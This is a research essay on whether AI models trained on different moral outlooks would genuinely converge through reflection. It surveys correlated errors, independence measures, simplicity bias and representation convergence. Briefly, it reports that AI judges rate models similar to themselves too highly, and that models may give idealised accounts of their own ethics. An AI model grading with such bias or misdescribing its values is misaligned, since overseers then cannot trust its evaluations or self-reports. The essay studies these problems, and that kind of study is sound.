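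Fine-tuning on material from one culture changes the model itself, so the new outlook doesn't depend on an instruction. Survey answers are convenient for this because they come with a country and a date. But they don't include people's reasons, and a model trained on them might learn how Egyptians or Swedes answer questionnaires and little else. Essays, sermons and court judgments would also give it arguments to reason with. However, they would introduce more unwanted differences, in style and factual beliefs for instance, and the experimenter would have to check that these differences didn't cause the later changes in the model's moral views.

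### How deep do the differences go?

The best evidence that trained differences carry over to new topics comes from the four-constitution study, whose models saw requests for harmful help in training and general moral statements in the test. How well the differences carry over depends on the training examples. The gap in agreement between the consequentialist and deontological copies, averaged across the four kinds of statement, was about 34 points after training on many kinds of request and 35 after training on harassment requests alone, but only 18 after training on requests about illegal acts alone. An experimenter who chose the wrong prompts could therefore lose almost half the difference between the models that will do the reflecting, even with the same constitutions.

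Del Pinal and colleagues put each statement to the models once and didn't argue with the reply, so their results don't show whether the trained values would withstand objections. A model reflecting on its values has to face objections, many of them its own, and shallowly trained opinions might give way at the first one. If the models all then fell back on the outlook they had before the constitutional training, that would look like convergence. One sign of this would be end points that resemble the helpful-only model's answers.

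Further training could also weaken the values a model learned from its constitution. Training on fewer than a thousand examples cut one copy's agreement with deontology from 63% to 13%, and I see no reason why another thousand couldn't restore it. If a model reflects by learning from its own revised answers over many rounds, each round might weaken the original constitution's influence, whatever the answers say. A simple check is to train a copy for just as long on recipes or travel advice and see whether its moral views drift too.

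### Why copies of one model are siblings

Models fine-tuned from one base model learned the same facts and mistakes from the same pretraining text, and they have mostly the same parameters. In the four-constitution study the overlap was extreme, because the researchers froze the helpful-only model's parameters and trained only a small set of additional ones for each copy. In this last stage, each copy was trained on less than half a million tokens, a tiny fraction of even talkie's pretraining data.

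According to the persona selection model, a theory of post-training that Del Pinal and colleagues set out to test, a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and post-training mostly selects one and refines it. The consequentialist and deontologist models would then be even more closely related, as two characters learned by the same pretrained model. If they came to agree after reflection, it might be because pretraining produced only one pattern for what a reasonable person says after thinking hard.

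Models trained on different constitutions may also share a teacher model. Hermes 3 wrote the safe answers for all four constitutions. In the co-worker example, its rewrites under every constitution appeal to "integrity", a word that occurs in only one of the four texts. This is only one example, and the word suits the topic, but it shows how a teacher model's habits can end up in every model trained on its answers.

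In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output appears unrelated to the trait. If that happened here, removing every moral sentence from the training data wouldn't be enough to keep the models' moral reflection independent. For example, if the experimenter used arithmetic exercises written by the consequentialist copy to improve the deontological copy's reasoning, the deontological copy might also become somewhat more consequentialist. The risk is presumably greatest between copies of the same model, because their parameters are so similar that the same change is likely to affect both in similar ways.

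To test for this, the experimenter can train one copy on exercises written by the consequentialist and another on the same kind of exercises written by the helpful-only model, then test both copies on the moral statements. If the first copy is more consequentialist, the reflectors can't safely learn from each other's text on any subject.

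## How can the independence of the models be measured?

An experimenter needs to know how far apart the models' moral views are at the start and how likely the models are to make the same mistakes. A model trained on old newspapers and one trained on the present-day web may disagree about whether women should hold high office and still share a weakness in reasoning, such as preferring a neat general principle to a messy list of exceptions. If that weakness leads both models to the same wrong principle, they will converge despite starting far apart, and the experimenter could not have predicted the shared mistake from their starting views.

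Engineers have studied shared mistakes for decades in software, where it is possible to check who is right.

### What happened when programmers worked separately?

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from the same specification without talking to one another. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million. Engineers trusted the idea enough to run two versions of the software that controls the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310.

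Knight and Leveson ran the best-known test of the independence assumption in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

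Six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the inputs. But the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Even if every program had failed on one input in a hundred, which is worse than any of them did, independent failures would produce eight at once only about once in five billion inputs. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem they had found hardest.

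In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Among pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both had failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs.

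Many of these failures came from a single mistake in geometry. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle can cover them when they form a long, flat triangle. Agents from different makers took this same shortcut. Other failures came from an ambiguity in the specification, which every agent had received. A badly worded question in a moral questionnaire could likewise push every reflector in the same direction.

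Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a vote among three. So extra versions are useful even when they aren't independent, though less useful than if they were.

### Why isn't isolation enough?

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, developed a theory of why programs fail together even when their authors work separately. The theory depends on the fact that some cases are harder than others. Let the difficulty of a case be the probability that a program chosen at random, from all those that such programmers might write, fails on it. Two programs written separately both fail on that case with a probability equal to its difficulty squared. Averaging over all cases gives:

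P(both fail) = mean of (difficulty²) = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

Suppose that half the cases have a difficulty of 0 and the other half 0.2. The mean difficulty is 0.1, so independence predicts that both programs fail on 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of cases. But they both fail on half of 0.2 × 0.2, which is 2%. The extra 1% is the variance in difficulty, so joint failures match the prediction only if every case is equally hard.

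Isolating the reflectors prevents them from copying one another, but it doesn't remove errors they already share. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports results on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, the random variation in its answers was almost uncorrelated between runs. But across questions, the average errors of two different models correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 after adjustments that limit the influence of a few extreme questions. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than the rest.

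Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to programs written by different methods, so that a case can be hard for one method and easy for another. The formula for methods A and B is:

P(both fail) = (mean difficulty for A) × (mean difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

The covariance is positive when the same cases tend to be hard for both methods, and negative when the cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. A variance can never be negative, so two programs can do better than independence only when the covariance is negative.

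Suppose moral questions have right answers. A model trained on old texts is wrong on 20% of questions about the family and none about debt, while a model trained on modern texts is wrong on 20% of questions about debt and none about the family. If there are equally many questions of each kind, each model is wrong on 10% of all questions, but they are never wrong on the same one. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of questions, so the covariance of their errors is 0 − 0.01 = −0.01. Agreement between these two models would therefore be better evidence that an answer is right than agreement between two independent models with the same error rates.

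Diversification is meant to force this kind of diversity, but it works only if it changes which questions the reflectors get wrong. Different starting views don't guarantee that. Ron and colleagues conclude that varying the model, the agent system and the programming language did not amount to using fundamentally different methods. Using two models with different constitutions but the same pretraining may not amount to that either.

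### How many independent reflectors are ten reflectors worth?

If n reflectors have errors with an average correlation of r, a standard formula gives the number of independent reflectors that would be equally informative:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. The average of n independent errors has 1/n of the variance of a single error. A correlation of r between the errors multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1) × r, because errors in the same direction don't cancel out.

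Ten reflectors with r = 0.5 therefore count as 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. In the example where half the cases have a difficulty of 0.2, r is the extra 0.01 divided by the variance of a single program's failures (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09), or about 0.11. Ten programs like that count as five independent ones.

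In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) applied the formula to language models that judged which of two replies was better. Their main group was five small models, each used with two different prompts, which made ten judges. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten counted as about 3.5 independent judges.

Three much stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time. But the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three counted as 1.4 independent models. All three made the same error nearly eight times as often as would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, because when three accurate models all reject the official answer, the models are sometimes right. Hossain and colleagues found that adding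 random mistakes to the key barely changed the correlation among the small models, but the strong models make so few errors that a few mistakes in the key could change their correlation much more.

Strong and weak models shared few errors. Adding the five small models, each with one prompt, to a group of six strong ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. Training a second copy of a model with a different random seed added only 0.11. Running extra copies of a reflector would therefore add little independence, and adding a very different kind of reflector would add more. But a weak model may be independent merely because it reasons badly. A majority vote of the three strong models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for all eleven in the mixed group.

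The average correlation also doesn't show which reflectors are correlated with each other. Suppose four of ten reflectors are perfect copies of one another and the other six are independent. The average correlation is 0.13, and the formula gives an effective number of about 4.5. But the experimenter could get seven independent sources by counting the four copies as one, so she should check the correlation for every pair before averaging.

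### How similar are language models' mistakes?

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so total agreement is a poor measure of shared error. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked only at questions that two models both got wrong, and counted how often the models chose the same wrong answer. They used existing results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests.

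| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed with each other more. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, despite having no publicly stated connection.

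Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because test writers design some wrong answers to be tempting. People presumably fall for the same ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time, often because one wrong option was especially attractive. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote didn't always match it.

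Models' failures are also correlated in open-ended work. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs that twelve models had written for 224 problems. Combining three programs by majority vote gave 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and less than 30% when one model had written all three.

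Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, offer a more refined measure called CAPA, which corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models take a test with four options per question, and each gives the right answer 70% of the time. If they were independent, both would be right on 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of the questions. Both would be wrong on 9%, and they would pick the same wrong option on a third of those, or 3% of all questions. They would therefore agree on 52% of the questions by chance. If they actually agree on 76%, they exceed chance by 24 percentage points out of a possible 48, so their similarity is 0.24 ÷ 0.48, or 0.5. A score of 0 means that they agree as often as independent models would, and a score of 1 means that they always agree. CAPA also uses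 the probabilities that each model gives to all the options, so a near tie counts differently from a confident choice.

Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, and that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, one Qwen judge estimated that a small Qwen model was right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67%, but on the multiple-choice version of the test, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. This is a serious problem for any plan to have AIs grade each other's moral philosophy, because a grader could favour reasoning that resembles its own.

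Three teams have found that stronger models share more of their mistakes. The convergence experiment needs models that reason well, and those are the least likely to be independent. The cause is still uncertain. Hossain and colleagues trained three small models further on human preferences and found that the models' errors became slightly less correlated, so that kind of training alone probably doesn't explain the similarity.

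### What if nobody can score the answers?

All these measurements require an answer key. Knight and Leveson used a reference program as theirs, and CAPA's chance level depends on how often each model is right. Ethics has no agreed answer key, so the comparison with software doesn't hold at this point.

To see how much is lost, assume again that every moral question has a right answer, yes or no. When two models disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. When they agree, they are either both right or both wrong. The two error rates therefore add up to:

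rate of disagreement + 2 × rate at which both are wrong

If the models disagree on 30% of the questions, an observer knows only that their error rates add up to at least 30%. They may never be wrong together, or they may be wrong together on every question where they agree. Asking more questions of the same kind won't show how often they are wrong together. Statisticians can sometimes estimate error rates without an answer key by comparing three or more sources, but the usual methods assume the errors are independent, which is what is in doubt here.

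For the same reason, the experimenter can't put the correlation between the models' moral views into the formula for the effective number. Two models that were very good at finding moral truths would give highly correlated answers because they would both be right. Their success would then lower the effective number, as if they weren't independent.

She could instead measure error correlations on questions that have known answers and assume that moral errors behave similarly. This is worth doing but gives only a rough guide, because the correlations vary by subject. The ten small judges had a correlation of 0.18 on a general test and 0.27 on a set of human preferences collected for safety research. On the safety set, which is probably closer to ethics, the three strong models had a correlation of 0.60 and agreed with the human labels only 71% of the time. When the models agree with each other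 but not with the human labels, they may share a bias, or the people may be mistaken.

Even a perfect answer key would not always make it possible to measure independence. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't establish independence for software that must almost never fail, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it. Models that reflect on moral questions don't have to be nearly that reliable, but their most important shared errors might concern a few unusual questions that a general test would barely cover, such as the moral status of artificial minds.

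### How can researchers measure the distance between moral views?

The distance between models' views, unlike the independence of their errors, can be measured without knowing which view is right. But the result can depend heavily on the measure. Suppose one model rates three moral claims at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and another rates them at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Their ratings are perfectly correlated because the second model's are 0.4 lower on every claim. Yet if a rating of 0.5 or more counts as acceptance, the second model rejects two claims that the first accepts. A researcher who used correlation would find no disagreement for reflection to resolve, so the average difference between the models' ratings is a better measure of convergence.

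Comparing the models' wording is riskier. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto for a social media page. They turned each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated how close the lists were. For the 25 models they describe in detail, average similarity between different models' replies ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

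Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and showed that replies to the same request score high on similarity even when their ideas differ. Pairs of replies with different ideas had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so this effect doesn't explain all of their similarity. But neither team compared the models with people, who might also answer the same requests in similar ways, such as by calling time a river.

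On moral questions, the measure could give high similarity scores to texts that share a topic but not a view. For example, an essay defending a wife's duty to obey and an essay attacking it could score as very similar because both discuss marriage, authority and promises, even though they reach opposite verdicts.

In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) tried to infer 39 models' values from their choices instead. Each model first freely rated five statements from 0 to 5. One was that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings, and another was that it is acceptable to risk harming a few people to save many. In each of 160 further rounds, the model chose one of 100 ready-made sets of ratings. The sets were constrained so that a model often had to accept a less preferred rating on one statement to get a more preferred one on another.

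Such choices can contradict one another. If a model picks set X when Y is available, and later picks Y when X is available, no stable preference explains both choices. Seror compared each of the 39 models with 1,000 simulated ones that chose at random, and kept the seven that were more consistent than at least 95% of their simulated counterparts. If all 39 had chosen at random, about two would have passed.

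Seror then grouped the seven models by their choices. He drew about 20 choices from each model and looked for the largest group of models whose combined choices a single set of preferences could roughly explain. He set that group aside and repeated the search among the rest. He did this for 500 draws and measured the similarity of two models as the share of draws in which they landed in the same group. Similarity ranged from 24% to 48%. Seror concluded that the models share a moral core with real variation around it, probably inherited from their training data.

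That conclusion is stronger than the method supports. Seror points out that two models can make substantially different choices and still fit a single set of preferences. He also had to set a loose standard of consistency, 0.333 on a scale where 1 is strict, because the least consistent of the seven models scored no higher. It would help to know how often two samples of one model's own choices fall in the same group. If they did so only 50% of the time, a score of 48% between two models would mean the models were almost identical.

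One small Llama model strongly disagreed with all five statements when it could answer direct questions freely, but its choices implied preferred ratings between 2.2 and 2.8. Its uniform disagreement may have been a blanket refusal that masked milder views. But a model that chose almost at random might also seem to prefer the middle of the scale, so neutral results like these are hard to interpret.

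Another limit of questionnaires is that models may not describe their own ethics accurately. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) asked models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 to describe their ethics and resolve five classic dilemmas. The models' judgments were broadly similar and usually stressed preventing harm and being fair, though their reasons differed more. Some refused to choose until pressed. Neuman and colleagues warn that models may idealise their ethics when describing them. If so, agreement may show only that companies have taught their models to describe themselves in similar ways.

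Models also contradict themselves. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, gave three fairly small models several versions of the same moral scenario, changing only the framing and keeping the ethical theory fixed. They translated the replies into formal logic and found contradictions in up to 78% of the comparisons, though the rate varied widely between scenarios and theories and was sometimes negligible.

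This instability can produce false convergence. Suppose two models have the same view of a claim, and each says yes 80% of the time and no otherwise. If an experimenter asks each model once, they will disagree 32% of the time. If reflection then makes both more decisive, so that each says yes 95% of the time, they will disagree only 9.5% of the time. The measured disagreement has fallen by more than two thirds, although the models' views never differed. The experimenter can avoid this error by asking each model about each claim many times, in several wordings, and averaging the answers before comparing the models.

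## Could deep learning itself make the models agree?

Models trained on quite different texts can still share an inductive bias. Any body of text leaves many moral questions open, and the learning method could lead every model to the same answers to those questions, whether or not the answers are right.

Deep networks usually fill gaps in their training data with something simple. Researchers know a fair amount about how this happens, but they have much less evidence on whether it affects models' moral views.

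### Why do networks favour simple rules?

Each setting of a network's parameters makes it compute a function, a rule that gives an output for every possible input. Many settings produce the same function. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that a very large share of the settings produce simple functions and very few produce complicated ones. So a network with random parameters would probably compute a simple function, even before training.

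A network with only three parameters shows the effect. Suppose it judges whether it is wrong to harm something, using two facts about the thing:

score = a × (feels pain) + b × (lives in the sea) + c

Each fact counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and the network outputs "wrong" if the score is above 0. There are four kinds of thing to judge, such as an ox, an octopus, a stone and a sponge, and each can be judged wrong or not, so 16 rules are possible. If a, b and c can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. More than half of them produce one of the two simplest rules, with 12 settings never outputting "wrong" and 4 always outputting it. Eleven other rules are each produced by one setting. No setting produces the remaining three, which include "wrong if exactly one of the facts is true".

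*Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) describes how the 2018 team tested the idea on deep networks. They gave untrained networks random parameters, looked at which yes-or-no functions the networks computed, and found a bias towards simple ones.

The explanation is quite general. A few lines are enough to describe how a network turns parameters into a function: fill in the numbers, then run the network on each input. Most of the functions it could compute would take far longer to describe. Such a short procedure produces a complicated function only if the parameters happen to supply all the complications, whereas many different parameter settings can produce the same simple function. The argument has other conditions, one of which is not well understood, according to the 2018 paper.

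Training may add a bias of its own. Gradient descent, the usual method, starts from random parameters and changes them in many small steps, each reducing the errors on the training data. Among the settings that fit the data, it may reach some more easily than others, and so favour certain functions more than their share of those settings would predict. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) cites a paper titled "SGD on neural networks learns functions of increasing complexity" (SGD is a common form of gradient descent). According to the title of another paper it cites, the ability of networks to generalise can be explained without any bias from gradient descent. If the second paper is right, switching to a different training algorithm would leave most of the overall bias in place.

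*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) points out that a network's preference for simplicity improves its predictions when the data follow a simple pattern, and probably makes them worse when the data are closer to random. Pictures of handwritten digits follow fairly simple patterns, but we don't know whether morality does. If the right moral view is a single principle, networks might find it easily. If it is a long list of duties to weigh case by case, they might all agree on a principle that is too simple.

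### Two libraries with the same gap

Suppose a researcher trains the three-parameter network once on each of two imaginary libraries, one of old English sermons and the other of Chinese legal cases. The moral judgments in the two libraries differ on many things, but in both, beating an ox is wrong and breaking a stone is not. Neither library contains anything about how to treat sea creatures. The test question is whether it is wrong to torment an octopus.

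The texts don't settle whether tormenting the octopus is wrong. Four of the 16 rules fit what the texts say about oxen and stones, and two of those four condemn tormenting the octopus. But three parameter settings fit the texts, because a must be 1 and c must be 0, while b can be −1, 0 or 1. The octopus scores above 0 if b is 0 or 1, so two of the three settings condemn tormenting it. It scores exactly 0 if b is −1. If training is equally likely to end at any setting that fits, each network condemns tormenting the octopus with a probability of two thirds, rather than the half it would be if each fitting rule were equally likely.

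That effect is small because the network is tiny. A method that always chose the simplest rule that fits, "wrong if it feels pain", would reach the same verdict every time with either library.

The models might disagree about the octopus before they reflected, one loosely associating it with food and the other with monsters. When they then looked for a principle that fitted their firmer judgments, both would find the simple one and apply it to the octopus, and the experimenter would record convergence.

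Many readers will like that answer, but the same tendency could produce a terrible one. Suppose both libraries discuss only adult humans and stones. The rules "hurting something is wrong if it feels pain" and "hurting something is wrong if it can talk" then fit the libraries equally well, and it may be easier to tell from a text who is talking than who is in pain. Both models could learn the rule about talking, and agree that there is nothing wrong with hurting a baby.

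A shared preference for simplicity can also make views diverge, as it did for Anna and Ben in the formal model of reflective equilibrium. The danger of false agreement is probably greatest on questions that all the training texts leave open.

### Do good models come to represent the world in the same way?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the bolder claim that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they are trained on different kinds of data. A representation is the long list of numbers that a network turns an input into before it produces an output. The hypothesis is named after Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. In the analogy, pictures and texts are different shadows of the same world.

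The researchers compared a vision model with a language model using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures closest to it in the vision model and the ten other captions closest to its caption in the language model. The similarity score is the share of these neighbours that match, averaged over all the pictures. If a violin's picture and caption have two of their ten neighbours in common, the violin scores 0.2. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance.

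The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it matched the vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike. But the highest score between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16, so fewer than two neighbours in ten matched. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

They suggest several causes. Fewer representations work well enough for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and a bias towards simplicity narrows the choice further. They also mention a social cause, since AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning and build for the same hardware.

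The mathematical argument in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" assumes that each kind of data preserves all the information about the underlying events. The paper acknowledges that real data don't, and gives "I believe in the freedom of speech" as an example of an idea that a picture might not be able to express. Most moral claims are also hard to express in pictures, so the match between how models represent pictures and captions is weak evidence about how they would represent moral claims.

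Several teams re-examined the hypothesis in 2026. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some measures give high scores to unrelated networks. One is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole arrangement of the items instead of just the nearest neighbours. Its chance score rises with the number of dimensions in the representations. Researchers also tend to report the best-matching pair of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from, so a high score by chance is more likely.

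To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures no longer matched their captions, measured how similar the models still seemed, and used the result as the new zero point. The correlation between CKA and language ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are coming to agree on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also describes performance as linked to similarity only on the neighbour measure.

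Even the neighbours may not be very close. In a small collection, the nearest match to a picture of a car might be any vehicle. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million items, and the overlap between a language model's nearest matches and a vision model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008, though the two still agreed on broad categories. They also found that, among recent language models, those that did better on reasoning tests no longer matched vision models more closely.

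Another of their results matters more for the convergence experiment, because the reflectors would all be language models. When they compared two models of the same kind, such as two language models, the overlap in the large collections stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. The reflectors might therefore be much more alike than the comparison with vision models suggests. But one of these pairs was two sizes of the same language model, and shared training text could easily explain why they matched.

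In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the critics reached different conclusions because some used stricter tests of agreement than others. They also show that the correction for chance can remove a trend when applied to the best-matching pair of layers. For one family of language models, it turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, similarity still rose with model size. They therefore treat convergence in the overall arrangement as an open question.

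*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates which items are related from how far apart they are. According to Shi and colleagues, it finds growing agreement between models about relations across the whole collection, as measured by the shortest set of links that joins all the items. But about 88% of the links that models share in this test join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the test mostly repeats the neighbour measure.

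Some philosophical critics object to drawing conclusions about reality from similar representations, however good the measurements are. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that convergence doesn't establish a single underlying reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations are similar, but argues that Huh and colleagues never make clear what the representations are converging on. They can't be converging on the probabilities of events in the world, because those probabilities are not a representation. A moral realist who wants to infer moral truth from agreement between models would similarly need to explain how the agreement supports that conclusion.

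### Would shared representations mean shared values?

Even if the hypothesis were entirely right, models could still disagree about ethics because they could weigh the same features differently. Suppose two models both represent a wife's refusal to obey her husband as 0.9 for disobedience and 0.8 for freedom. One calculates wrongness as the disobedience score minus half the freedom score, gets 0.5, and judges the refusal wrong. The other uses half the disobedience score minus the full freedom score, gets −0.35, and judges the refusal not wrong.

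The consequentialist and deontological copies of Mistral 7B came close to this. They shared most of their parameters but disagreed sharply about utilitarian statements.

An accurate model of the world also includes what people think about morality. A model could represent both what most people said about marriage in 1900 and what most say now, without being committed to either view.

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They divided each model's layers at the point where its representation first contained some sign of whether its answer would be right. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and only 0.274 after it. Models were also slightly more alike on problems where they gave different answers (0.951) than on problems where they gave the same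 one (0.906).

Untrained networks with random parameters were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so architecture alone may make networks look similar, and training may reduce the similarity. But the high scores are doubtful because Usama and Chang didn't correct CKA for chance. CKA overstates similarity most when there are few problems relative to the count of numbers in each representation, and they used 800 problems, while a typical representation has thousands of numbers. This bias is less likely to explain the drop between early and late layers, because a model's representations usually have the same count of numbers in every layer.

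Shared representations could still influence values indirectly. How simple a rule is for a network depends on the features the network already has. If every model already had a feature for harm but had to combine many features to represent honour, all of them would more easily arrive at principles about harm.

### Do preferences become more alike as models improve?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied preferences directly. They took 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them. From the choices, they worked out each outcome's utility, a number for how strongly the model prefers it. Models don't always choose consistently, so each utility is a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ:

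P(model prefers x to y) = Φ((μ of x − μ of y) ÷ √(σ² of x + σ² of y))

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If the means are 1 and 0 and both spreads are 0.5, the model chooses the first outcome about 92% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues then compared the models' lists of utilities. Models that scored higher on a broad test of knowledge had lists more like each other's, and this held across different families of models. The researchers call this utility convergence.

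The models' pretraining texts overlap heavily, which could explain why the models agree. Mazeika and colleagues suspect it does, but they didn't test this with models trained on separate texts. Similar post-training is another possible cause, since most developers reward much the same polite and cautious answers.

Some of the trend may come from stronger models being more consistent, rather than from convergence. The weaker models more often preferred x to y, y to z, and z to x, and this noise can hide existing agreement. If half the variation in each list is noise, two models with identical underlying preferences will show a correlation of only about 0.5.

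Careful reflection would also be unlikely to produce some of the models' preferences. GPT-4o, for example, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues also used further training to move a model's preferences towards those of a simulated citizens' assembly. The change carried over to new scenarios, so any bias deep learning has didn't make those preferences unchangeable.

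In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) searched inside 14 models from Western and Chinese developers for the concerns that a well-known psychological theory treats as the foundations of morality: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. To find a model's direction for care, they averaged its internal numbers over scenarios about care and subtracted the average over other scenarios. If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction would be (2, 0), and only the first number would distinguish care.

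They then tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled with the five concerns. The models separated the concerns in much the way people do. Pushing a model's internal numbers along one of the directions also changed its moral answers predictably.

The base models already had the pattern, though post-training altered parts of it. Shared post-training therefore can't fully explain it, but shared training text could. People write about loyalty and fairness as different things, and psychologists have written a lot about these five concerns in particular. Yu and colleagues also chose the five in advance, so they were unlikely to find a very different arrangement. A model with a direction for authority can also detect appeals to authority without giving them weight.

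Running the same analysis on Lüshi-1840, the model trained on Chinese text from before 1840, would be a useful test. If that model separated the same concerns in the same way, modern psychology and the modern web would be poor explanations, but human nature would still be a good one.

### How much difference can training methods make?

*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) offers some of the best evidence that networks can differ. The researchers compared 82 image-recognition models with a standard one, counting the images that only one model in each pair got right. In the main comparisons, all the models were 74% to 78% accurate, so the differences weren't simply due to one model being better.

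The models' mistakes overlapped most when only the random starting parameters differed. The overlap was smaller when the training settings differed, and it kept shrinking with different architectures, then different training objectives, then different datasets.

The standard model was right 76.5% of the time and a very differently trained one 75.5%, but they differed enough that combining them raised accuracy to 83.4%. A model trained on captioned pictures from the web was better at recognising man-made things, while the standard model was better at nature. The most different models tended to have both a new dataset and a new objective, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. An experimenter would need a factorial design, which varies the dataset and the objective separately.

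The many mistakes that strong language models share don't contradict the 2021 result, because those models have similar architectures, objectives and training texts.

Researchers still can't predict how much difference a given change in training will make. Shi and colleagues proved that, in a simplified mathematical setting, two learners with different objectives come to agree on which pairs of items are closer together, but not on the exact distances. Their tests within that setting confirmed the main predictions, but several of those predictions failed for trained networks outside it.

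### What would change the bias?

A new random seed, which gives training a different random start, would do very little to remove the bias, because the bias is a tendency across all seeds. In the octopus example, about 67 of 100 seeds would lead to condemnation, whichever library the researcher used. Running many seeds is still worthwhile because it shows how strong the tendency is.

A new architecture changes which rules are simple for the network, so it could change how the network fills a particular gap. But the argument about short procedures applies to almost any large network, so the general preference for simplicity would probably remain. If reflectors with different architectures all agreed on one simple principle, this preference could still explain their agreement.

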